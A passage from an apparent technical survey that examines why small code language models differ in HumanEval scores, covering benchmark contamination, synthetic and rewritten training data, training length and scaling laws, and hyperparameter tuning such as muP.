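phi-1 isn't the only model with this problem. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public corpora for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. One corpus was the Pile, and the other was the Python part of The Stack that StarCoder's developers used.

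They first compared each solution's text with every stretch of the same length in the corpus and kept the 500 most similar. They then ran a plagiarism detector, made for programming courses, that compares program structure, so renaming variables doesn't hide a match. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave it the maximum score of 100.

By this measure, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's, and The Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%. The Stack's figures are high even though its developers had already searched for the benchmarks' text and removed what they found. The earlier Stack experiment on contamination used the same kind of text search, so it probably missed many solutions too.

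Riddell and colleagues then scored three base models without the problems whose solutions each had seen:

| Model | HumanEval, all | HumanEval, unseen | MBPP, all | MBPP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 30.5% | 22.6% | 41.6% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | 14.6% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 9.8% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

Every score fell, but the ranking stayed the same. StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP shrank from 23.8 to 16.8 points, which suggests that contamination explains part of the gap between models of similar size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Riddell and colleagues removed a different set of problems for each corpus. On HumanEval the lead hardly shrank, and StarCoderBase's score went from three times Pythia's to over five times.

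A matching solution also isn't proof of a leak, because easy problems have short, common solutions. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the closest match in The Stack was a graph function that used the same one-line trick. A model could solve such a problem because it is easy, without having seen the answer.

StarCoderBase did better on the MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data than on the rest. To check whether those problems were just easier, Riddell and colleagues looked at how other models did on them. Pythia and CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, generally did worse on those problems. This suggests that the problems weren't just easier, and that seeing the solutions helped StarCoderBase.

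Other studies have also found that overlap is common. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether training examples were rewordings of HumanEval problems. They found rewordings of 31 of the 164 problems in a 4 GB sample of The Stack. They also found rewordings of 21 problems in CodeAlpaca, which has only 20,000 examples, all written by an OpenAI model, and of 26 in a synthetic set of 27,000 Python exercises (not the one used for phi-1). *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder benchmark, includes a manual review of MBPP that lists contamination as a significant problem.

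### Do the gains hold up on new problems?

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at the AI company Cohere searched GitHub for each HumanEval problem and found every one at least 43 times (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024). They point out that a synthetic dataset may cover the benchmark even without leaks, because the number of short, self-contained interview questions is limited and a set of a hundred thousand synthetic ones may include most of them.

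To test models on problems they couldn't have seen, Matton and colleagues paid people with competitive programming experience to write 161 new ones, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). They then trained a version of Cohere's Command R model with and without evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 coding questions and answers. Adding it raised the HumanEval score by 9 points and the MBPP score by 2, but left the LBPP score unchanged.

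This is the clearest evidence that synthetic data can raise HumanEval scores without improving programming more generally, but it comes from only one model and one dataset. LBPP is also harder than HumanEval, so a gain in basic skill might not show up there.

Gaps between models of similar size persist on LBPP. In Matton and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 62% of HumanEval and 27% of LBPP, Code Llama 7B Instruct solved 39% and 14%, and Mistral 7B solved 31% and 11%. The best of the three solved at least twice as many problems as the worst on both benchmarks. Across 28 models, HumanEval and LBPP scores are strongly correlated, although some models rank noticeably lower on LBPP's new problems.

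The phi models have a mixed record outside HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues reported 55.5% on MBPP for phi-1, but Hasan and colleagues measured only 22%, though the two groups' HumanEval scores for it were nearly the same. A likely reason is that phi-1 depends on getting problems in the docstring format it was trained on, while MBPP gives plain one-sentence descriptions.

A different kind of test, *CRUXEval* (2024), gives a model a short function and asks it to predict the output for a given input, or to find an input that would produce a given output. Models trained on data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including the phi models and two fine-tuned versions of Code Llama 34B, clearly beat their base models on HumanEval, but none did significantly better than plain Code Llama 34B on CRUXEval. Among models not trained on such data, such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, a higher HumanEval score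 usually went with a higher CRUXEval score.

Scores also depend on how the problems are worded. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) describes versions of HumanEval that state the same problems at greater or shorter length. The scores of instruction-following models fell by 3 to 4% on average, which may mean that they had adapted to the original descriptions. The drop is much too small to explain why one model would score twice as high as another of the same size.

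Microsoft continued to rely heavily on synthetic data in larger models. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the 14B phi-4 scored higher on HumanEval and HumanEval+ than every other open-weight model in the report's comparison, including much larger Llama models. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, so these scores don't show whether phi-4 would do as well on new problems.

### Rewriting code instead of inventing it

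A model can also rewrite existing programs, which avoids the difficulty of making it invent hundreds of thousands of different ones. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, did this to build a 16.1-billion-token dataset called SwallowCode. They started with 41 million Python files from The Stack v2 and processed them in four stages:

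1. They dropped files that Python itself can't parse, which left 37 million.
2. They ran a program that checks coding style, and dropped files that scored below 7 out of 10 or consisted mostly of comments. This left 24.1 million.
3. Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, rewrote each file in a consistent style, with clear names, docstrings and notes on the type of each input.
4. The same model rewrote the result again so that it would run on its own and use an efficient method. If a file was trivial, the model was to turn it into something more educational.

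They tested each stage by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens. Code made up 16% of this text, and only the code changed between runs. The rest was mostly Japanese and English prose. The architecture, settings and number of tokens stayed the same, so this is one of the better-controlled experiments on training data:

| Code used in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
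| Original files | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Stage 1: valid Python only | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Stage 2: style check | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| Stage 2, then only files Llama 3.3 rated 6 or higher | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| Stage 3: style rewrite | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| Stage 4: second rewrite | 54.0% | 48.1% |

Filtering added less than 3 points on HumanEval and rewriting added 14.5, a gain too large to attribute to chance. SwallowCode also beat Stack-Edu, a dataset that others had filtered for educational value, by 17 points, and by about 10 points in a shorter run that started from a different model, Qwen2 7B.

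Training on equal parts rewritten and unrewritten files gave a score of only 41.2%, far below the midpoint between the scores from training on either kind alone. The reason isn't obvious, but the model may imitate whichever style a prompt evokes, and half of its training files were still messy.

The model's MBPP score, by contrast, fell by about 10 points after the style rewrite. Fujii and colleagues attribute the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, while the rewritten code follows the Python convention of lowercase names. The model therefore changed the names to lowercase, and the tests couldn't find the functions. The team concluded that MBPP was unsuitable and left it out of the other experiments.

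Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't rescore the programs with the names repaired, so it's unclear whether SwallowCode improved or harmed the model's MBPP answers. The same effect may have helped on HumanEval, because the rewriting model turned ordinary files into self-contained functions with docstrings and type hints, which is what a HumanEval problem looks like. Some of the 14.5 points may come from better code and some from code in the right format, and the experiment can't separate the two.

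Fujii and colleagues searched SwallowCode for exact or very similar copies of HumanEval prompts and found none, but Yang and colleagues showed that such a search can miss rewordings. Llama 3.3 may also have memorized the benchmark and reproduced parts of it. Fujii's team tested for this only in mathematics, where their rewritten text still improved the score on a benchmark newer than the model's training data.

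*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study of rewritten web text, suggests that direct copying from benchmarks is rare. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million rewritten documents shared ten consecutive words with any of the study's benchmarks. That search has the same limitation, and the documents weren't code.

### Synthetic data in a full training run

Qin and colleagues tested several ways of processing data for their 3B model, daVinci-LLM. In their rewriting experiment, a large model cleaned up and reorganized mathematical text. This raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7 points, but the average code score by only 0.35.

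For code, they tested filtering files based on a large model's ratings. After 500 billion tokens, the filtering added 0.27 points on HumanEval and 3.4 on MBPP. They also added synthetic questions and answers based on code repositories, which raised programming scores substantially but had little effect on other subjects.

Too much of this material can lower code scores. In the first stage that used question-and-answer data, scores rose as the data's share of the mix grew to about 30%, then collapsed at higher shares. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model was trained repeatedly on too few examples, since only about 26 billion tokens of the data concerned code. In the next stage, a share of 70% worked well.

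The finished 3B model, daVinci-LLM, solved 61.6% of HumanEval and 49.0% of MBPP. OLMo 3, an open 7B model, solved 59.1% and 50.6%, and Llama 3.2 3B solved 33.2% and 36.8%. A 3B model can evidently match a 7B one and score far above another 3B model, but synthetic data was only one part of daVinci-LLM's training. The model also processed 8 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, more than StarCoder used and over 300 times as many as phi-1 used.

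### The cost of the model that writes the data

Phi-1 took little compute to train, but that doesn't count the compute GPT-3.5 used to write its synthetic training data. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, at 2 operations per parameter for each token, GPT-3.5 used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations to write about a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises, almost as many as it took to pretrain phi-1 on them.

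Training GPT-3.5, which wrote the synthetic data, took far more computation than training phi-1. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, but GPT-3.5's predecessor GPT-3, also with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train on about 300 billion tokens. That is nearly 800 times phi-1's total.

The SwallowCode team measured 23,703 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips for the style rewrite alone, compared with 1,580 hours for one of the training runs that used the data. The rewrite figure doesn't include the training of Llama 3.3. Having Llama 3.3 only rate the files would still have taken 19,477 hours, and it barely improved the score.

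Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model and generate the data depends on the question. A developer who can download SwallowCode or already has access to a strong model doesn't have to do most of that computation, and one dataset can serve many models. But phi-1 isn't evidence that 4 × 10²⁰ operations are enough to reach 50% on HumanEval from raw public code, because part of what it learned came from a model trained with far more.

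## How much does a longer training run buy at a fixed size?

CodeGen-Mono 2.7B scores four times as high as PolyCoder on HumanEval. Data cleaning can't explain the difference, but longer training might. CodeGen-Mono processed about 15 times as many tokens, and PolyCoder's developers stopped training because they ran out of computing time, not because the model had stopped improving.

Longer training usually helps, especially when a model has processed few tokens for its size, but each doubling of the token count brings a smaller gain. The extra tokens also have to be the right kind of text. GPT-Neo 2.7B processed almost 11 times as many tokens as PolyCoder, yet on average it solves only about one more HumanEval problem.

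### PolyCoder's short run

Xu and colleagues trained PolyCoder on one machine with eight Nvidia RTX 8000 GPUs. The machine took about six weeks to process 39 billion tokens. At that speed, it would have needed about 20 months to get through the 577 billion tokens that Gunasekar and colleagues list for CodeGen-Mono. (Christopoulou and colleagues put that figure at 650 billion, which makes little difference here.)

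These are token counts for six models with 2.5 to 2.7 billion parameters. The operations come from the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens:

| Model | Tokens | Python tokens | Operations | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder 2.7B | 39B | 2.5B | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.6% |
| Codex 2.5B | 100B, after GPT's own training | 100B | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 21.4% |
| PanGu-Coder 2.6B | 387B | 387B | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 23.8% |
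| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 420B | 4.3B | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 6.4% |
| Replit 2.7B | 525B | unknown | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 21.9% |
| CodeGen-Mono 2.7B | 577B | about 150B in its last stage | 9.3 × 10²¹ | 23.7% |

Compute alone also predicts these scores badly for models other than GPT-Neo and PanGu-Coder. Codex used about a sixth as much compute as CodeGen-Mono and came within 2.3 points of it. The table leaves out the compute used to train the GPT model that Codex started from, but Chen and colleagues found that starting from a trained model didn't improve the final result.

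GPT-Neo's long run helped so little because most of its text wasn't code. Its training collection, the Pile, is mainly English, and only about 32 billion of the 420 billion tokens were code. CodeGen also scored low until it trained further on code. Nijkamp and colleagues report that its 2.7B version solved 6.70% of HumanEval after training on the Pile alone, almost exactly the same as GPT-Neo. Two later stages of training on code raised its score to 23.70%.

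### Counting Python tokens doesn't settle it either

HumanEval is a Python benchmark, and the number of Python tokens a model processed in training, where known, separates the top four models in the table from PolyCoder and GPT-Neo. CodeParrot, a 1.5B model trained only on Python, doesn't fit this pattern. It processed 26 billion Python tokens, ten times as many as PolyCoder, but scored lower, at 3.58% compared with 5.59%.

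CodeParrot is smaller than PolyCoder, but its size probably didn't hold it back, because the 110M version scored 3.80% after the same number of tokens. CodeParrot predicted ordinary Python files better than PolyCoder and GPT-Neo did, though it was worse at writing functions from English descriptions. When Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on unseen GitHub files (lower is better), CodeParrot got 2.95 on Python, compared with 3.00 for GPT-Neo and 3.18 for PolyCoder.

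Xu and colleagues suspect that the English in the Pile, especially technical discussion from sites like Stack Exchange, helped GPT-Neo with such descriptions. That seems plausible, since a model has to understand the request before it can write the function. Training on 26 billion tokens may also be too little. When Kocetkov and colleagues trained a 350M model on the CodeParrot dataset for 236 billion tokens, it reached 11.23%, three times the score with a quarter of the parameters and nine times as many tokens. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of the dataset.

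PolyCoder did better on C files, where it had a lower perplexity than Codex (2.33 against 2.55). Its training data contained 55 GB of C but only 16 GB of Python (about 6% of the total), the language HumanEval tests.

### Training the same model for longer

SantaCoder is a cleaner test, because Ben Allal and colleagues trained nearly the same 1.1B model for two different lengths. Each experimental run used 118 billion tokens and took 3.1 days on 96 GPUs. The final model trained on 236 billion tokens, and pass@100 on the Python version of HumanEval rose from 36% to 49%.

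The final run also added the comments filter and stricter near-deduplication, but each of these had added only a point or two on its own. Unless the filters work much better together than apart, the longer run added about 10 points. The gain in pass@1 is less certain, because pass@1 was 12% at the shorter length and published figures for the final model range from 14% to 18%.

Doubling the run did not help with another task, restoring a line removed from a working Python function. The final model got 44% of the lines exactly right, and the shorter runs with the same filters got 44% and 45%.

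Xu and colleagues also compared copies of their PolyCoder models saved at 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, or about 26 and 39 billion tokens. The 2.7B model improved on every HumanEval measure, most of all on pass@100. The 400M model gained little, and its pass@100 fell. They conclude that longer training helps the larger model more because it still had more to learn from the data.

That conclusion makes sense, though the evidence is thin. The 400M model solved only about 19 of the 164 problems even with 100 attempts at each, so a small drop could be noise. The comparison also favors the longer run. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually so that the final adjustments are small, and PolyCoder was still partway through that schedule at 100,000 steps. A run planned to end there would probably have done better than a copy saved at that point in a 150,000-step run.

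These results allow a rough estimate of what PolyCoder's pass@100 would have been with CodeGen-Mono's 577 billion training tokens, almost four doublings of its own total. Its actual pass@100 was 17.7%. If each doubling multiplied that by as much as SantaCoder's did, PolyCoder would have reached between about 47% and 59%, depending on whether we allow for the filters. CodeGen-Mono reached 57%, so a longer run could plausibly explain most of the gap. But GPT-Neo's pass@100 was only 21.4% after 420 billion tokens, so the estimate holds only if the extra tokens included far more Python than PolyCoder's mixture did.

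Some models stop improving well before that, as did the 350M model that Gunasekar and colleagues trained on unfiltered Python.

### Balancing size against tokens

Training compute grows with the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), so a developer with a fixed budget can pay for a longer run only by building a smaller model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the best split. They trained over 400 models of general text, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss, L:

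L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

At a fixed size, more training tokens shrink only the last term of the formula, so the loss can never fall below E + A / N^α. Each doubling of D cuts the last term by the same percentage, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

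For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce it equally, which happens when α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β. If extra tokens would reduce the loss more, the developer should train a smaller model for longer.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how to split compute between model size and training tokens, and all three found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for every model and took losses from partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with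 a schedule matched to their length.

They tested their result against Gopher, a 280B model trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This work led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule as a yardstick for other models.

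PolyCoder was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, not far from 20, so by this rule its developers chose a reasonable size for the compute they had. But the rule only describes the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. A model can keep learning past 20 tokens per parameter, and PolyCoder was certainly still learning when its training ended.

### Code needs more tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla rule comes from general text, and code seems to behave differently. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of GitHub code, which the OpenCoder team had already deduplicated and filtered. They measured each model's loss on a private company's codebase.

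They then trained three more models at a larger budget of about 5 × 10²¹ operations each, split in different ways:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37B | 127B | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27B | 341B | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34B | 567B | 0.2585 |

The 2.27B model beat a model almost three times its size trained with the same compute. The differences in loss are small (1% to 2%), and the team ran each model only once, but the result agrees with the prediction from the 117 smaller runs.

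Fitting the Chinchilla formula to those runs gave:

L = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

This formula can estimate how much a longer run would lower the loss of a model of PolyCoder's size. With 2.7 billion parameters and 39 billion tokens, the size penalty is about 0.014, the token penalty is about 0.053, and the predicted loss is 0.286. Doubling the tokens four times lowers the predicted loss to 0.276, 0.268, 0.262 and then 0.257. The first doubling lowers it by 0.010 and the fourth by half as much.

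Doubling PolyCoder's parameters instead, with the tokens unchanged, would save only 0.004, less than half as much as doubling its tokens. At CodeGen-Mono's 577 billion tokens, doubling either the tokens or the parameters would save about 0.004, so by this formula CodeGen-Mono was close to the point where a longer run and a bigger model would help equally.

These figures are only a guide. The formula's predictions for the three larger models were off by 2% to 3%, and 577 billion tokens is far beyond the range of the runs it is based on. The formula also predicts loss on company code, and CodeParrot shows that a lower loss on Python files doesn't guarantee a higher HumanEval score.

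Luo and colleagues prefer Farseer, a more flexible formula in which larger models learn more efficiently from each token. Its average error on their runs was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula. Under both formulas, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget. Under Chinchilla, the best use of ten times the compute is about 2.4 times the parameters and 4.2 times the tokens.

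Luo and colleagues think code needs so many tokens because public code is repetitive. A model soon learns the common patterns, and then has to train on a lot of familiar code to find anything new. If that's right, better data should lower the number of tokens needed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' work, cites research that found this for general text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio for web text at only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. However, the ratio in those experiments was about the same for every method of selecting the data, so the link with data quality is not firmly established.

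Luo and colleagues also tested whether adding English helps by repeating all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% ordinary English text, and again with the proportions reversed. Adding English lowered the loss on code for very small models that had little code to learn from, but raised it for models with 940 million parameters, however many code tokens they had. This is weak evidence against the idea that English text gave GPT-Neo its edge over PolyCoder, because the test measured how well the models predict code, and HumanEval also requires them to understand an English description.

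### Why developers train far past the balance

Developers of small models now routinely go well beyond even 150 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 2.7B | 39B | 14 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |
| StarCoder | 15.5B | 1T | 65 | 9.3 × 10²² |
| SantaCoder | 1.1B | 236B | 215 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| StarCoder2 15B | 15B | 4.1T | 273 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
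| OpenCoder | 8B | 2.5T | 313 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7B | 3.5T | 500 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| StarCoder2 3B | 3B | 3.1T | 1,030 | 5.9 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | about 15T | 1,900 | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| daVinci-LLM | 3B | 8T | 2,700 | 1.4 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 and daVinci-LLM are general models, and the others are code models. The operation counts for StarCoder2 come from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) and include training on an extra 200 billion tokens of longer documents. The other counts are calculated with the usual rule, which can be quite inaccurate. For SantaCoder's shorter run, the rule gives 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations, while Ben Allal and colleagues report 1.05 × 10²¹, about a third more.

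Developers train for this long because of the compute needed to use the model afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models built this way "inference-optimal", where inference means running a finished model. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, against 6 in training, so users match the compute of the whole training run once they have processed three times as many tokens as the developers did. For StarCoder2 3B, that would be a little over 9 trillion tokens. A popular model can exceed that, and its size then affects total compute more than the length of its training did.

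In the three runs by Luo and colleagues, the 1.34B model took about as much compute to train as the 2.27B model and ended with a loss 1.9% higher. But it has 41% fewer parameters, so it needs about 41% less compute to generate each token. A developer who expects heavy use may well accept the higher loss, particularly for code completion, where people also want an immediate answer.

StarCoder2's results suggest that a longer training run can bring a small model level with a much larger one. The 3B version solved 31.7% of HumanEval, and the 15.5B StarCoderBase solved 29.3% under the same test. The scores are effectively tied, though the 3B model has a fifth of the parameters and used about two-thirds of the training compute. Its developers had also switched to a newer dataset and changed the architecture, so the longer run accounts for only part of the result.

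At nearly the same size, StarCoder2 15B processed four times as many tokens as StarCoderBase and scored 46.3%, a much larger gain of 17 points. The same changes in data and architecture also apply to this comparison.

### Running out of new code

Long runs soon use up the supply of good public code, so developers repeat it. StarCoder2's developers trained for 4.5 to 5.3 epochs, so the 7B model's 3.5 trillion training tokens came from repeated passes over about 660 billion tokens of data. They took the practice from earlier research by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues.

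A repeated token should be worth less than a new one. The runs by Luo and colleagues measure only the value of new tokens, because their pool of 896 billion tokens was larger than any run. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, tested repetition more directly. They made two training passes over 64 billion tokens of one programming language. For comparison, they made one pass over the same tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. They measured the loss on the first language in both cases.

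For six of the seven languages, adding data in a second language helped more than a second pass over the original data. Python was the exception, since a second pass helped slightly more than adding JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go or Rust, and only adding Java helped more. The paper's text and its table give different losses for some languages, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the result for Python fits PolyCoder's poor results. About 94% of PolyCoder's training tokens were in 11 other languages, and for a Python benchmark even a second pass over the Python files might have helped more.

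Yang and colleagues also trained 420 models, covering ten sizes, six token counts and the same seven languages. In every language, adding data lowered the loss more than adding parameters did, and Python benefited most from both. The models had at most 3.1 billion parameters and were trained on at most 64 billion tokens, so the finding applies to the early part of a training run, where PolyCoder's training stopped.

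The cleaning experiments suggest that a handful of passes does little harm, though the limit depends on the data. Kocetkov et al. and Wei et al. both got good results from four to nine passes over clean files.

Even new tokens can stop helping in some languages. StarCoder's developers scored the base model after every 200 billion tokens. In several widely used languages, the scores were still rising at a trillion tokens. In R, which had much less training data, the score dropped sharply between 800 billion tokens and the end of training. The R programs had small mistakes, such as omitting an absolute value, on problems that earlier checkpoints had sometimes solved. The developers found no pattern in the problems gained and lost, so the drop seems to be mostly noise.

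### A short run on better text

The base version of phi-1, before its fine-tuning on exercises, is the strongest example of a high score without a long training run. It solved 29% of HumanEval with about 1/230 of StarCoder's training compute, while StarCoder solved 33.6%. SantaCoder, which is nearly the same size as phi-1, processed more than four times as many tokens and solved at most 18%.

Some of that saving only moved the cost to GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks, but most of phi-1's pretraining text was filtered public code.

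More training on this text may not have helped. Gunasekar and colleagues trained for 36,000 steps, or about 12 passes over the data, and then used the copy saved at 24,000 steps, after about eight. They don't explain the choice, but they would presumably have kept the later copy if the last four passes had clearly improved the model.

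## How much does hyperparameter tuning matter?

"Expert Tuning" is the last of the three factors in the survey by Zan and colleagues, and it has the least evidence behind it. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a training run, but switching between settings that a competent team might plausibly pick usually changes HumanEval and MBPP scores by a few points, far less than many of the gaps between models of the same size.

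### What the settings do

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, can be too high or too low. Suppose a model had a single parameter, w, and its loss were w², so that the best value is 0. Each step would then multiply w by (1 − 2 × learning rate):

- At a learning rate of 0.1, w shrinks by 20% per step and soon gets close to 0.
- At 0.001, w shrinks by only 0.2% per step. A short run ends long before w gets near 0, which wastes most of the compute.
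- At 1.1, each step overshoots. w changes sign and grows by 20% every time, so training diverges.

Real models have billions of parameters, but learning rates that are too low or too high cause the same two problems.

A larger batch makes each training step more reliable because it gives a less noisy estimate of which direction to change the weights, but it also means fewer steps from the same text. PolyCoder trained for 150,000 steps. With the 2 million tokens per batch that OpenAI used for Codex, the same text would have lasted for fewer than 20,000 steps.

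The learning rate also changes during a run. Warmup raises it from near zero over the first steps, when the parameters are still random and large steps are risky. The decay schedule then lowers it. Most code models of 2021 and 2022 used a cosine schedule:

learning rate at step t = peak rate × ½ × (1 + cos(π × t / T))

T is the step at which the rate reaches zero. Halfway through, the rate is half its peak.

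The context window was 1,024 tokens for CodeParrot, 2,048 for PolyCoder and 4,096 for Codex. A longer window lets a model use more of a file but takes more memory and computation. Window length should matter little for HumanEval, where a description and its solution together average about 630 characters, or roughly 200 tokens.

### What the survey offers

Zan and colleagues plotted the learning rates of six strong models against their sizes and found that larger models used lower rates. The plot includes no weak models, so it can't show that strong models were better tuned. It also can't explain differences between models of the same size, because it links the learning rate to size.

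The link between model size and learning rate is also loose. The survey's table of settings for all 27 models lists a learning rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for FIM, a 6.9B model from OpenAI, and a lower one, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, for the 2.7B PolyCoder. Many entries are blank, and at least one is doubtful. The table gives CodeParrot's learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Xu and colleagues give 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times as high. The most consistent choice was the optimizer. Nearly every model used Adam or a variant of it, so that choice can't explain why their scores differ.

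In their survey, Zan and colleagues report that a 165M-parameter model with an 8,000-token context window did about as well on APPS, a collection of harder programming problems, as a 20B model with a 2,000-token window. They took this result from a 2022 paper by Arutyunov and Avdoshin, and they don't say whether the two models had the same training data. An average APPS description and solution together come to about 2,200 characters, which fits easily into 2,000 tokens, so it isn't clear why the longer window would help so much.

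The survey's own HumanEval figures show no advantage from a longer context window. PyCodeGPT, with 110 million parameters and a 1,024-token window, scored 8.33%, while PolyCoder, with 160 million parameters and a 2,048-token window, scored 2.13%. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the window no better than the survey's does.

### Predicting good settings from small runs

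Developers can't try many settings on a large model, so they search on small ones and transfer the result. This is difficult because the best learning rate changes with model size.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others developed maximal update parametrization, or muP, to keep the best base learning rate about the same at every model width. Each output of a layer sums contributions from all its inputs, and Adam changes every weight by about the same amount. In a layer twice as wide, a step at the same learning rate can therefore change the output about twice as much. To correct for this, muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width and rescales the initial weights to match.

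This makes the search take much less compute. A version of PolyCoder with a width of 256 instead of 2,560 would have about 38 million parameters, or 1.4% of the original. Twenty trial runs at that size, each on as many tokens as the full-size run, would together take less than a third of the full-size run's compute.

muP has limits, however. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictable Scale* that it requires changes to the model's initialization and attention. It also doesn't tell developers how to adjust the learning rate for more data, or which batch size to use.

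Li and colleagues looked for rules by brute force. They trained 3,700 models on a mix of web text, mathematics and code, using nearly a million GPU hours. The models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. For each combination, the team tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and then fitted two formulas:

best learning rate ≈ 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

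best batch size ≈ 0.58 × D^0.571

Doubling the number of parameters N, leaving out the vocabulary table, lowers the best learning rate by 39%, and doubling the number of training tokens D raises it by 24%. A plot of learning rate against model size alone, like the survey's, therefore leaves out an important factor, the number of training tokens.

The team left the largest case, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, out of the fit and tested the formulas on it by training 120 models with different settings. The formulas' settings gave a loss only 0.09% above the best. Older formulas gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above the best, which are still small gaps. The loss hardly changes near the best settings, so a modest error in choosing them has little effect.

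### What PolyCoder lost by not tuning

PolyCoder is a good example of an untuned model because Xu and colleagues mostly kept GPT-2's settings. Each full-size run took six weeks, so trying ten settings would have taken them more than a year on the same machine.

They did shorten the decay schedule from 320,000 steps to about 160,000 to suit their run of 150,000. If the cosine schedule ends at zero, the learning rate was at about 1% of its peak when training stopped, whereas the original schedule would have left it at 55%. Given the budget, this was probably a good decision.

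The formulas from Li and colleagues roughly show how far off PolyCoder's other settings were. For its size and token count, they give a learning rate of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, four times what the team used, and a batch of about 650,000 tokens instead of 262,000. Smaller batches usually need lower learning rates, so the team's learning rate was probably too low by less than a factor of four.

In the 1B test, the rule from Kaplan and colleagues set a learning rate about a fifth of the one the new formula gives, and the resulting loss was 0.95% above the best. The scaling law for code that Luo and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with PolyCoder's parameters and tokens would need about 20% more tokens to lower its loss by 1%. CodeGen-Mono 2.7B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as PolyCoder, so poor settings probably explain only a small part of the gap between their scores.

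This estimate extrapolates the formulas well beyond the 1B models they were derived from, and PolyCoder was trained on quite different data. The comparison with SantaCoder gives the estimate some support, though. SantaCoder's developers used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of what the formula suggests for its size and run length, and it still scored far higher than PolyCoder on HumanEval. Measuring the effect directly would require retraining PolyCoder with tuned settings on the same data and for the same number of tokens.

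### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's gradients (the directions in which the loss changes fastest) into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each parameter's step based on that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all pretrained with Muon.

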